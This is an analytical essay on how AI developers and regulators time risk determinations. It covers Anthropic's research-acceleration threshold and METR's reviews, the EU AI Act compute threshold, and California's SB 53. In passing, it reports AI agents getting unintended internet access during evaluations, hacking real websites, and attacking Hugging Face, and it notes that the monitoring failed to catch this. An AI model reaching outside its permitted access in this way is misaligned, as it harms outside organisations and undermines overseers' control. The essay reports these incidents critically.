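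METR's most important criticism was that Anthropic had concentrated on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before reaching that point. METR also asked for indicators that would give an earlier warning. Six months later, Anthropic crossed its threshold through this kind of speedup.

By August, Anthropic's models had become too capable for its best tests of research tasks, so it had less evidence of that kind. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence. In the public version of its risk report, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

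METR later read the unredacted version. It calculated that Anthropic's own figures there implied a factor of 1.97, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports. The public statement was literally true, but readers could not tell from it that the shortfall was only 0.03 of a year of baseline progress, or about 11 days. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

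METR published the August review on 5 November, along with a broader assessment of Anthropic's pace, which was based on 11 weeks of access to internal data between mid-August and late October. thezvi quotes the assessment's main findings. METR had scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. It relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

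METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

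The table lists these estimates alongside Anthropic's statements about the threshold. The entries for the prospectus and the Mythos 5.2 system card come from Zinner's quotations, and those for the Opus 5.5 and Haiku system cards come from thezvi.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Estimated pace | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public Risk Report, covering the period to 15 July | Less than 2x | Not crossed |
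| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5x | – |
| Before METR's reports | Claude Haiku system card | About 1.7x | – |
| 26 October | Original prospectus | – | No current model designated as crossing; acceleration might be recognized only afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | – | "May imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) | – |
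| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | 1.97x, implied by the private figures | Crossing by 15 July plausible |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | – | This model not considered to have crossed, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment | – | Crossed, on the basis of expectations |

According to thezvi, adding Anthropic's newer internal models to the calculation raised the multiple from about 1.7 to 1.9, so the multiples don't form a single series. Anyone with only the public models would have found less acceleration, or could have argued that there was none apart from one jump in the spring.

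Anthropic's last two statements are also compatible. On 9 November it was assessing one model, while the prospectus a day later was about the company's whole research programme and the models it expected to build.

### Measurement difficulty

METR's interval contains the threshold of 2. If the interval is read as a rough probability distribution around 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the true factor exceeds 2. Deciding whether the threshold had been crossed would have taken a good deal of judgement either way.

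METR's benchmark figure could also be too high. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR cautioned that the acceleration might not extend beyond well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade automatically, to messier work. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent increase look bigger than it was. METR's researchers didn't fully agree about the results.

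AI's share of the speed-up makes the determination harder still. METR's best guess, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the pace is 1.9 times the old rate, the increase is 0.9, and causes other than AI account for 20% of that, or 0.18. Without AI, progress would then be running at 1.18 times the old rate. Compared with that counterfactual, the speed-up is:

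1.9 ÷ 1.18 = 1.6

On one reading of the policy, this is the rate that Anthropic "would expect" without significant AI contributions, and the pace must be double both this rate and the historical rate. The overall pace would then have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate before Anthropic crossed the threshold. This calculation is rough because causes can reinforce one another and don't divide neatly into percentages. Still, two people could accept all of METR's figures and disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, looked at its report and Anthropic's policy and thought the company already had.

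Measurement difficulty can explain why Anthropic made no firm finding in August, but the rule it adopted in February is why that uncertainty left the company below the threshold. If the 2024 rule had still applied to this threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a convincing case that it was well below a factor of 2, which would have been hard with a private estimate of 1.97.

### Strategic delay

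A suspicious reader would start with the August wording. Anthropic had figures that implied 1.97 and published "less than a factor of 2", which most readers would probably not take to mean almost 2. The company controlled both the public text and the determination, so it had the opportunity to postpone an unwelcome finding.

The rest of Anthropic's conduct fits that account poorly. It gave METR the private report and 11 weeks of access to its internal data, and had two of its best-informed researchers help. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had started this process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. A company trying to avoid a finding would have little reason to invite experts to look for it. METR doesn't accept payment for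 such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

The judgement of METR's researchers matters most here. If most of them, after seeing the private evidence, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by 15 July, Anthropic could have honestly reached the same view. Their judgement doesn't settle what happened between July and November, when two more models finished training. Anthropic hasn't said publicly when its managers first thought the company had crossed the threshold.

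In his review of the August report, thezvi had predicted more generally that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic would modify the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. The company did change the wording of this threshold during 2026, but it declared a crossing when the evidence became strong in November.

### An early finding based on forecasts

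The filing better supports a different explanation, that Anthropic used the word "expect" as intended. Anthropic made the determination before results from current models required one, much as OpenAI's framework allows safeguards for models that are only forecast to become dangerous. Someone who believes AI research could soon accelerate much further should welcome this, since waiting for three generations of confirmed results could take most of a year.

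But it is hard to tell whether a finding based on forecasts came early or late without knowing when the forecasts first showed a doubling. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for future models, but the company redacted them. The filing doesn't identify the models, the expected acceleration or the date by which Anthropic expects it. McCandlish's remark shows that months earlier the company anticipated some acceleration, but not that it expected the pace to double.

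Most likely, the evidence was ambiguous in July and stronger by late October, and Anthropic then relied on its forecasts to settle the question. It may have been able to do this in August or September, but outsiders can't check because a company's expectations aren't public until it announces them.

### Anthropic's defence of its redactions

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's assessment. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic had also refused a few of METR's requests for data. METR could disclose how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and which conclusions depended on the redacted material. METR said the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal.

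McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said the company was still weighing the costs and benefits.

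The argument about a roadmap is reasonable for research methods. It is weaker for the overall multiple, because a competitor could learn from it that Anthropic is moving quickly but not how. METR published the 1.97 figure in November, and there is no obvious reason Anthropic couldn't have given it in August. The forecasts are a harder case because a detailed one might reveal training plans, but Anthropic could still publish the expected multiple and a date without describing the models.

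Newer terms give METR somewhat more freedom. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings and can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly.

McCandlish also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and its position relative to the policy. In the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic similarly promised to publish more on acceleration soon. Two days after the determination, Zinner had found no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. At the end of the month, chief executive Dario Amodei announced a delay to the company's next training run and a short waiting period before new models could help improve their successors.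 The Reuters article on his announcement, published in The Straits Times as *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, mentions METR's findings on acceleration but no report by Anthropic.

### Did the share sale bring the finding forward?

Anthropic became more candid with each version of its prospectus. On 26 October it warned that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it disclosed the determination and removed a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

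A share sale gives a company a deadline for resolving an awkward question, which a safety framework does not. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic's later promises to slow down, points out that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. If the company had sold shares on 19 November while describing the threshold as uncrossed, and then announced a crossing in December, investors could have asked what it knew when it sold them. Managers who might otherwise have waited for more data therefore had a reason to decide before the listing.

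However, METR's reports appeared in the same fortnight. Once METR had published a factor of about 2, the original wording would have looked out of date even without a share sale. Anthropic had seen METR's assessment before publication because it made the redactions. This could explain why it already wrote on 2 November that a crossing might be imminent. The dates are consistent with pressure from securities law, METR, or both.

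Disclosure may also have been attractive because research that moves twice as fast, though a danger under the safety policy, is a selling point for a technology company. Investors would have had much less reason to welcome a finding that a product could help someone make a biological weapon, so this episode is weak evidence that a share sale would lead a company to disclose that kind of finding sooner.

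### A cheaper finding

Weaker obligations probably made it easier for Anthropic to declare the crossing. In the Heron example, where untested models carry no obligation, a developer with a 30% chance of having crossed gains $14.4 million by waiting eight weeks if the obligations cost $10 million a week. If they cost only $2 million a week, and the developer still loses $4 million a week from unaddressed harm, the result is:

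0.3 × ($2m − $4m) × 8 = −$4.8 million

Waiting now loses money, so the developer has no financial reason to postpone the finding. Anthropic's experience fits this pattern. In February, under a more demanding policy, it determined that it was below a research threshold, though it was finding a crossing hard to rule out. In November, under a softer policy, it declared a crossing that existing models didn't clearly require. The two thresholds differed and the evidence had grown much stronger in between, so the comparison is only suggestive.

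Obligations that are easy to meet make honest findings more likely, but the findings then achieve less. At the extreme, a company with no obligations could announce every crossing promptly and carry on as before. Anthropic's threshold isn't quite that extreme, because the planned monitoring and outside review could matter a great deal if the company carries them out. For instance, METR's review in May found real errors in a published report.

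The effect of the November finding will depend partly on how far Anthropic had got with those plans. Its monitoring had failed badly earlier in the year. According to thezvi, AI agents had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times during evaluations, and hacked real websites in three cases. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to do a large review of its past records. A company with "eyes on everything" should have caught these incidents at the time. In the November filing, Anthropic didn't say whether it had reached that level of monitoring, only that it was "evaluating the implications" of having crossed the threshold.

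## The European Union's compute threshold and notification deadline

The first threshold in the EU AI Act depends on training compute, whereas Anthropic decided for itself when AI had sped up its research enough to cross the threshold. A developer can calculate its training compute before training begins, so it gains nothing under the EU's compute threshold by postponing a test.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that it is equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations. The provider of a model with systemic risk (the company that puts it on the EU market) must test the model, reduce any risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks.

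Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after a model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The second condition usually applies first, because companies plan large training runs and reserve computing power well in advance. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission therefore asks providers to estimate a model's total compute before the main training run starts. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

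### A planned run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations

Suppose that a smaller company than Heron's developer plans a model called Egret, with 200 billion parameters and a training text of 10 trillion tokens. The guidelines accept the same rule of thumb that gave Heron's figure:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25

They also accept a hardware-based estimate, which multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. If the company has 10,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second and average 40% of that, the run will take 3 million seconds, or about 35 days.

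The company finishes its estimate on 1 March 2027 and plans to start training on 5 April. Its notice is due by 15 March, three weeks before training begins. Egret won't pass 10^25 operations until about 4 May. If the two weeks ran from that date instead, the notice would be due on 18 May, more than a week after training had ended.

Putting off the estimate would gain the company little time. Under the guidelines, the company should make the estimate before the run starts, so even one made on 5 April would move the deadline only to 19 April. The company would also have trouble explaining how it had reserved 10,000 chips for five weeks without knowing roughly how much computation they would do.

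The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. The Commission allows an error of 30% either way, so Egret's true figure could be from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25. A company that honestly estimated 9 × 10^24 wouldn't have to notify at first, although its true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10^25. It would have to monitor its compute closely and notify the Commission once it knew the model would cross the threshold.

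### What applies while the Commission decides

A provider can argue in its notice that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the compute threshold. It can support this argument with test results or, before training, with forecasts. It can't rely on planned safeguards, because the European Commission treats a model that needs safeguards as posing that risk.

A provider that contests the classification is still bound by the obligations while the Commission decides. If the Commission rejects the provider's arguments, the obligations apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the obligations end only when it informs the provider. This rule is close to the full-obligation default in the worked model.

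A late notice doesn't postpone the obligations either. The Commission can designate a model it learns about by other means, and in both cases the obligations date from when the model met the condition. A company that withholds notice gains only a period in which the Commission doesn't know to check.

Notifying late carried little financial risk in the first year. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and companies already training or planning a model above the threshold had two weeks to notify the Commission. But the Commission couldn't impose fines until 2 August 2026, and said it would then fine providers who were "not fully compliant on that date". Under that wording, a company that notified in July 2026, eleven months late, would probably have escaped a fine.

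### Staying below the threshold

A company that can't gain much by waiting may still gain by keeping its compute below 10^25 operations. Egret's developer could do this by cutting its run by 17.5%, to 9.9 × 10^24 operations. Heron's developer would have to cut its run by 72%. The incentive is therefore strongest for companies whose models are already near the threshold, and these companies are unlikely to be the ones building the most capable models.

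A company can also change which compute it has to count. The European Commission wants providers to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, but lists several exceptions.

| Use of compute | Counts towards the threshold? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data, including data later discarded | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the company merges into this one | Yes |
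| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Experiments that only teach researchers better methods | No |
| Training a larger "parent" model from which this one learns | No |
| Safety evaluations | No |

The rule on merged weights prevents the simplest way of evading the threshold. A company that trained two models with 6 × 10^24 operations each and averaged their weights would have to count 1.2 × 10^25 operations. If it stopped a run just below the threshold and used the weights to start a "new" model, it would also have to count the earlier compute.

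The exception for parent models leaves more room. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Suppose that Heron writes 2 trillion tokens of training text for a model with 100 billion parameters, which trains on 12 trillion tokens in total. Writing text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so the count is:

- 6 × 10^11 × (1.2 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^24 for training the smaller model
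- 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 for the text that Heron writes

The smaller model's total is 8.8 × 10^24 operations, below the threshold, because the 3.6 × 10^25 operations that went into Heron don't count. Yet the smaller model could have much of Heron's ability. Companies have good commercial reasons to distil models, since small ones are cheaper to run, so distillation alone wouldn't show that a company intended to avoid the rule. The Commission might object to treating the two models as separate, because it regards a company's later development of a model as part of the same model's life. It lists distillation among the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

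A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Heron, a third is 1.2 × 10^25, so a company could use as much compute to modify Heron as Egret's entire training took without exceeding the limit. If a company can't find out or estimate the original compute of a systemic-risk model, its limit is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a model like Heron must notify the Commission itself.

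The Commission set the limit for modifications at a third of the original model's training compute, rather than at a fixed amount, because training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute on a larger model. It concedes that few modifications may currently reach that limit. Much smaller modifications can still make a model more dangerous, for example by removing its refusals.

### The Code of Practice

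The compute threshold determines which models a provider must examine. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers the tests. The code is voluntary and gives companies a way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign it must show that they comply by other means, and the Commission says they may face more requests for information.

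A signatory must write a safety framework that defines in advance:

- the points during a model's life at which it will run lighter evaluations, with reasons
- measurable risk tiers based on capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached
- the safeguards that each tier would require
- when it expects to have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached
- who is responsible for managing the risks, and how it will update the framework

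The forecast is especially useful against delay because it gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a dated prediction to compare with what happened. Outsiders had no such prediction for Astra. The company can give the forecast as a range or a probability distribution, but it has to explain its assumptions. Signatories must also log how and why they changed the framework, which would help the AI Office tell whether a change adapted the framework or weakened it.

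If Egret's developer has signed the Code and plans a release on 6 September 2027, its timetable looks like this:

| Step | Deadline | Date for Egret |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Two weeks after it knows the model will cross | 15 March |
| Confirm the framework | Four weeks after notifying, and at least two weeks before release | 12 April |
| Send the framework to the AI Office | Five business days after confirming it | 19 April |
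| Run lighter evaluations | At points the company has chosen | Company decides |
| Complete the full risk assessment | Before release | 6 September |
| Send the model report to the AI Office | By release | 6 September |
| Send the report with an extension | Up to 15 business days later | 27 September |
| Update the report | At least every six months for its most capable models | 6 March 2028 |

In a full assessment, the company must identify the risks, test for them, decide whether they are acceptable and add safeguards if they aren't. It must leave a safety margin for weak elicitation and for improvements after the test. It must repeat the full assessment if it has reason to think its earlier conclusion no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident or a material change in capability. If it deliberately changes a released model in a way that requires a new assessment, it must finish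 that assessment before the change reaches the market.

The AI Office can allow the 15-day extension only if it believes the company is acting in good faith. The company must still send an interim report without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. That report doesn't have to include the detailed test results, so the public could be using Egret for three weeks before the regulator sees them. This is almost as long as the 22 days Google took to publish a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but here the company must have finished its assessment before release, and the extension covers only the paperwork.

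### Dates the provider still chooses

The release date matters most, because the full assessment and the report depend on it. The Act makes it hard to dispute when a release has happened. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model in the EU in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. Adding the model to a chatbot or a phone app counts, so a company couldn't postpone its report by calling a public release "experimental".

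The European Commission counts a company's internal use of a model as a release if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that only helps researchers build the next model might not meet either condition. The company could then use it for months while only the lighter evaluations were due.

The provider also chooses when to run those evaluations. Samwald and colleagues suggest basing the dates on time, compute, stages of development or the number of people with access, but they set no minimum frequency. Egret's developer could schedule a single test at the end of training if it could justify that to the AI Office. The lighter tests are exempt from the technical standards for full evaluations, including the standards on elicitation. They are quick and cheap, as interim tests should be, but a reassuring result may mean very little,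 as in the worked example of a one-week test.

Other deadlines run from events that the company controls. The company has five business days to send an updated report, starting on the date its own managers approve the update. It should finish revising a report within a "reasonable" time after it learns of a reason to do so. It can skip a six-monthly update if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the current model's capabilities and tendencies haven't changed.

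The Code sets much firmer deadlines for reporting incidents. A signatory must normally report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and within two days if the model seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. The Code sets no comparable limit on the time between a worrying test result and a decision that the model has reached a risk tier. If Egret's evaluators got such a result in June, its managers could discuss it all summer, as long as they decided on the tier before release and took reasonable precautions in the meantime.

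### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules through the AI Office. It can demand information, evaluate models, order safeguards and remove a model from the market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate a model before release. That would let it test during the summer, while Egret's managers were still deciding.

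Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million. How much that deters delay depends on the chance of detection, as in the worked model.

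Corrective orders may deter companies more than fines. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) quotes Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, who expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its provider proves compliance could hurt more than a fine. Such an order would cancel the benefit of postponing tests to release on time.

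Outsiders can't observe a training run, so the AI Office will probably rely on insiders to learn of an undeclared one. It has opened an anonymous channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model that may deserve designation. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, the panel has 60 independent experts.

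The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data.

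Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, reports that the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". Mondaq says a company doesn't have to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, but can be fined for a misleading reply. Requests about general-purpose models fall under a separate article, which lets the Commission require documents. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

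Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received safety requests after their models broke into outside organizations that summer. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, spoke publicly about the requests in October. Neither account of the requests mentions a late notification or a postponed test.

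Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. One difficulty may be that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. If the Act doesn't cover models at that stage, the AI Office has much less power over a model while its developer is deciding whether and when to test it.

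### A poor measure that arrives early

The main objection to a compute threshold is that compute is a poor proxy for danger, and algorithmic progress makes it a worse one. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.8 a year. At that rate, a developer could match a model that took 10^25 operations with about 3.6 × 10^24 a year later and 1.3 × 10^24 after two years, so a dangerous model could fall well below the threshold.

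A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models as companies use more compute. The chairs who drafted the Safety and Security chapter assumed that the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, they accepted that the 10^25 threshold may have been appropriate when it applied to a handful of models, but warned that it may soon stop working. Raising the threshold would exclude more harmless models but miss more of the efficient and dangerous ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

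The Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capability but defends it as reasonably easy to estimate. It must adjust the thresholds when technical progress makes that necessary, and it can designate a capable model that used less compute. But a designated provider's obligations begin only when the Commission informs it of the decision, so providers of models below the threshold still have an incentive not to reveal capability.

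The better defence of the threshold is that the amount of compute is known before the model exists. This makes compute a reasonable trigger for notifying a regulator and starting to test, even though it can't establish that a model is dangerous. A false alarm also does less harm if it leads to a notice than if it halts development. Egret's developer has to notify the Commission in March but has until September to finish testing whether the model is dangerous.

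## California, New York and Illinois: laws that enforce a developer's own framework

Heron exceeds the EU's compute threshold but would not be covered by California's SB 53, which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The EU gives a company two weeks to notify a regulator, while California lets the largest developers set their own dates in a safety framework, which they must publish and are penalized for not following. Because these commitments are legally enforceable, developers have a reason to promise less.

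### What SB 53 requires

The main duties fall on "large frontier developers". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines these as companies that have trained or started training a model above the compute threshold and that, with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company with revenue of $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would therefore have no duty to write a framework until January 2028. Smaller developers must publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

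A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or evading control.

| Duty of a large developer | Deadline in the law | What the developer decides |
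|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | Review it every year; publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days | Thresholds, test dates and any deadline for a determination |
| Publish a report on a new or substantially modified model | By release | Which assessments to run; when a modification is substantial |
| Send the state summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The schedule, and how to assess the risk |
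| Report a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Neither deadline |

The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, and how it reviews the results before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. SB 53 doesn't specify the thresholds or the test dates, and it doesn't limit how long a company can take after a worrying result to decide whether a threshold has been crossed. The deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents don't set such a limit either, because an incident generally requires actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception.

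Companies get no equivalent of the EU's 15-day extension for the release report. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders were involved. A release means making the model available to third parties, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. A company might try to use this exception for a public release labelled "experimental", like that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it would have trouble persuading a court that it gave millions of ordinary users access mainly to evaluate the model.

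The 30-day deadline for publishing changes to a framework gives companies more leeway. A company could raise a threshold on 1 September, release a model on 3 September, and publish the new framework and the justification for the change on 1 October. The justification would help outsiders tell whether the company had adapted its framework or weakened it, but they might not see it until people had been using the model for four weeks.

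For models that stay inside the company, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk. If the developer hasn't yet assessed a new model, it has nothing to summarize. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't check when the assessments took place.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a large developer is following its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban should discourage a company from calling a model safe on weak evidence. It does less to discourage delay, because a company that puts off a test has no result to misstate.

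The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation. In the worked model, an eight-week delay gained the developer $14.4 million. Even if the state always detected the delay, a developer fined the maximum for one violation would be $13.4 million ahead. If a court treated each week as a separate violation and imposed the maximum for each, the developer would be $6.4 million ahead.

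### The incentive to write vaguely

Suppose Heron's developer trains a successor large enough to fall under SB 53. In one draft of its framework, the developer promises to finish testing within 30 days after training ends and to make a determination within another 14 days. In another draft, it promises to test "at appropriate points" and decide "promptly".

If testing takes 60 days, the company has broken the first promise, and anyone who knows the dates can prove it. Under the second, the attorney general would have to convince a court that 60 days was inappropriate. The good-faith exception widens this difference because it protects statements but not a company that misses its own deadline, although a court could consider the reasons for the delay when setting the penalty.

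Anthropic and Google DeepMind's early testing schedules show that these laws would put a developer with firm commitments at more risk than one with loose commitments. If SB 53 had applied in 2024, Anthropic would have breached it by finishing evaluations three days late. Google DeepMind was only "aiming" to test every three months, so it could have been much later without breaking a promise. Reporting four shortfalls that year could have exposed Anthropic to up to $4 million in penalties if each counted as one violation, though a court would probably have treated the three-day delay as minor.

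Raising the penalty would deter delay but make vague wording more attractive. Take an honest company that releases five models a year, has a 20% chance of missing its test date on each, and is caught half the time. Its expected penalties are at most:

- 5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million = $0.5 million a year under the present cap
- 5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × $30 million = $15 million a year if the cap were $30 million

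In the worked model, a $30 million fine would be just enough to deter the eight-week delay, because the break-even fine at that detection rate was $28.8 million. But the honest company could avoid the whole $15 million by deleting the date. A higher penalty therefore works well only if the law or a regulator also requires companies to state their dates.

It's hard to tell whether SB 53 has made any framework vaguer. Google DeepMind dropped its numerical intervals in February 2025, seven months before California enacted the law. Anthropic replaced its testing schedule in February 2026, soon after the law took effect, but gave other reasons. The current cap on fines is small for companies of this size, so a fine alone gives them little reason to rewrite their frameworks. A proven breach could harm them more by damaging their reputation or through other lawsuits.

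### GPT-5.3-Codex and an ambiguous clause

An early dispute under SB 53 concerned whether a clause in OpenAI's framework applied. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026, treating it as High in cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that the release had broken the law.

The clause requires extra safeguards for a model with High cyber capability, to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before release. OpenAI answered that the group had misread the clause (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The company called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI reads the clause as requiring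 the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods.

OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability. The company relied on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

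The critics made three objections:

- Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the relevant documents and didn't find them ambiguous.
- The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked long-range autonomy, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks of autonomous work.
- The Midas Project also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

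The third objection is the strongest, because it holds whichever reading of the duty is right. A company that explains an unclear duty on the day it releases the model can choose the reading after seeing the test results. OpenAI may have intended this meaning all along, but outsiders had no earlier text to check it against.

The second objection shows that OpenAI handled uncertainty inconsistently. Because it couldn't rule out High cyber capability, it treated the model as having it. But it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy, despite having no definitive test for that. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.3-Codex as capable of "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". Working on long tasks isn't necessarily the same as long-range autonomy, but this description makes it harder to confidently conclude from proxy tests alone that the model lacks it.

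The choice of default also affects the incentive to improve the tests. OpenAI says it is developing better evaluations of autonomy. Under its reading of the clause, the model already counts as below the threshold, so a better test could only add obligations. The company therefore has no financial reason to hurry.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex appears to have followed. Without a ruling, nobody knows whether a court would defer to a company's reading of its own framework. If courts do defer, developers will benefit even more from ambiguous wording.

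### Separate compliance documents

A company can also keep its ambitious promises in one document and its legal commitments in another. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. In autumn 2026, in a list of complaints about the company that thezvi reproduces, Calvin said the compliance framework was weaker than the main policy and had no binding provisions on internal deployment. He also said Anthropic was the first company to create such a document.

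If Calvin is right, the weakness matters for the timing of evaluations. A company can use a model internally for months before release, and during that time a binding clause on internal use may be the only promise the state could enforce. SB 53 requires a framework to cover how the company assesses and manages risk from internal use, but the company only has to describe its approach, and it could do that without committing to a test or a date.

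Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to Calvin at length. According to thezvi's summary, he defended both the compliance framework and the rewritten scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. He also pointed to sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including its support for SB 53. He said the company had argued for a stronger version of the bill than the one that passed.

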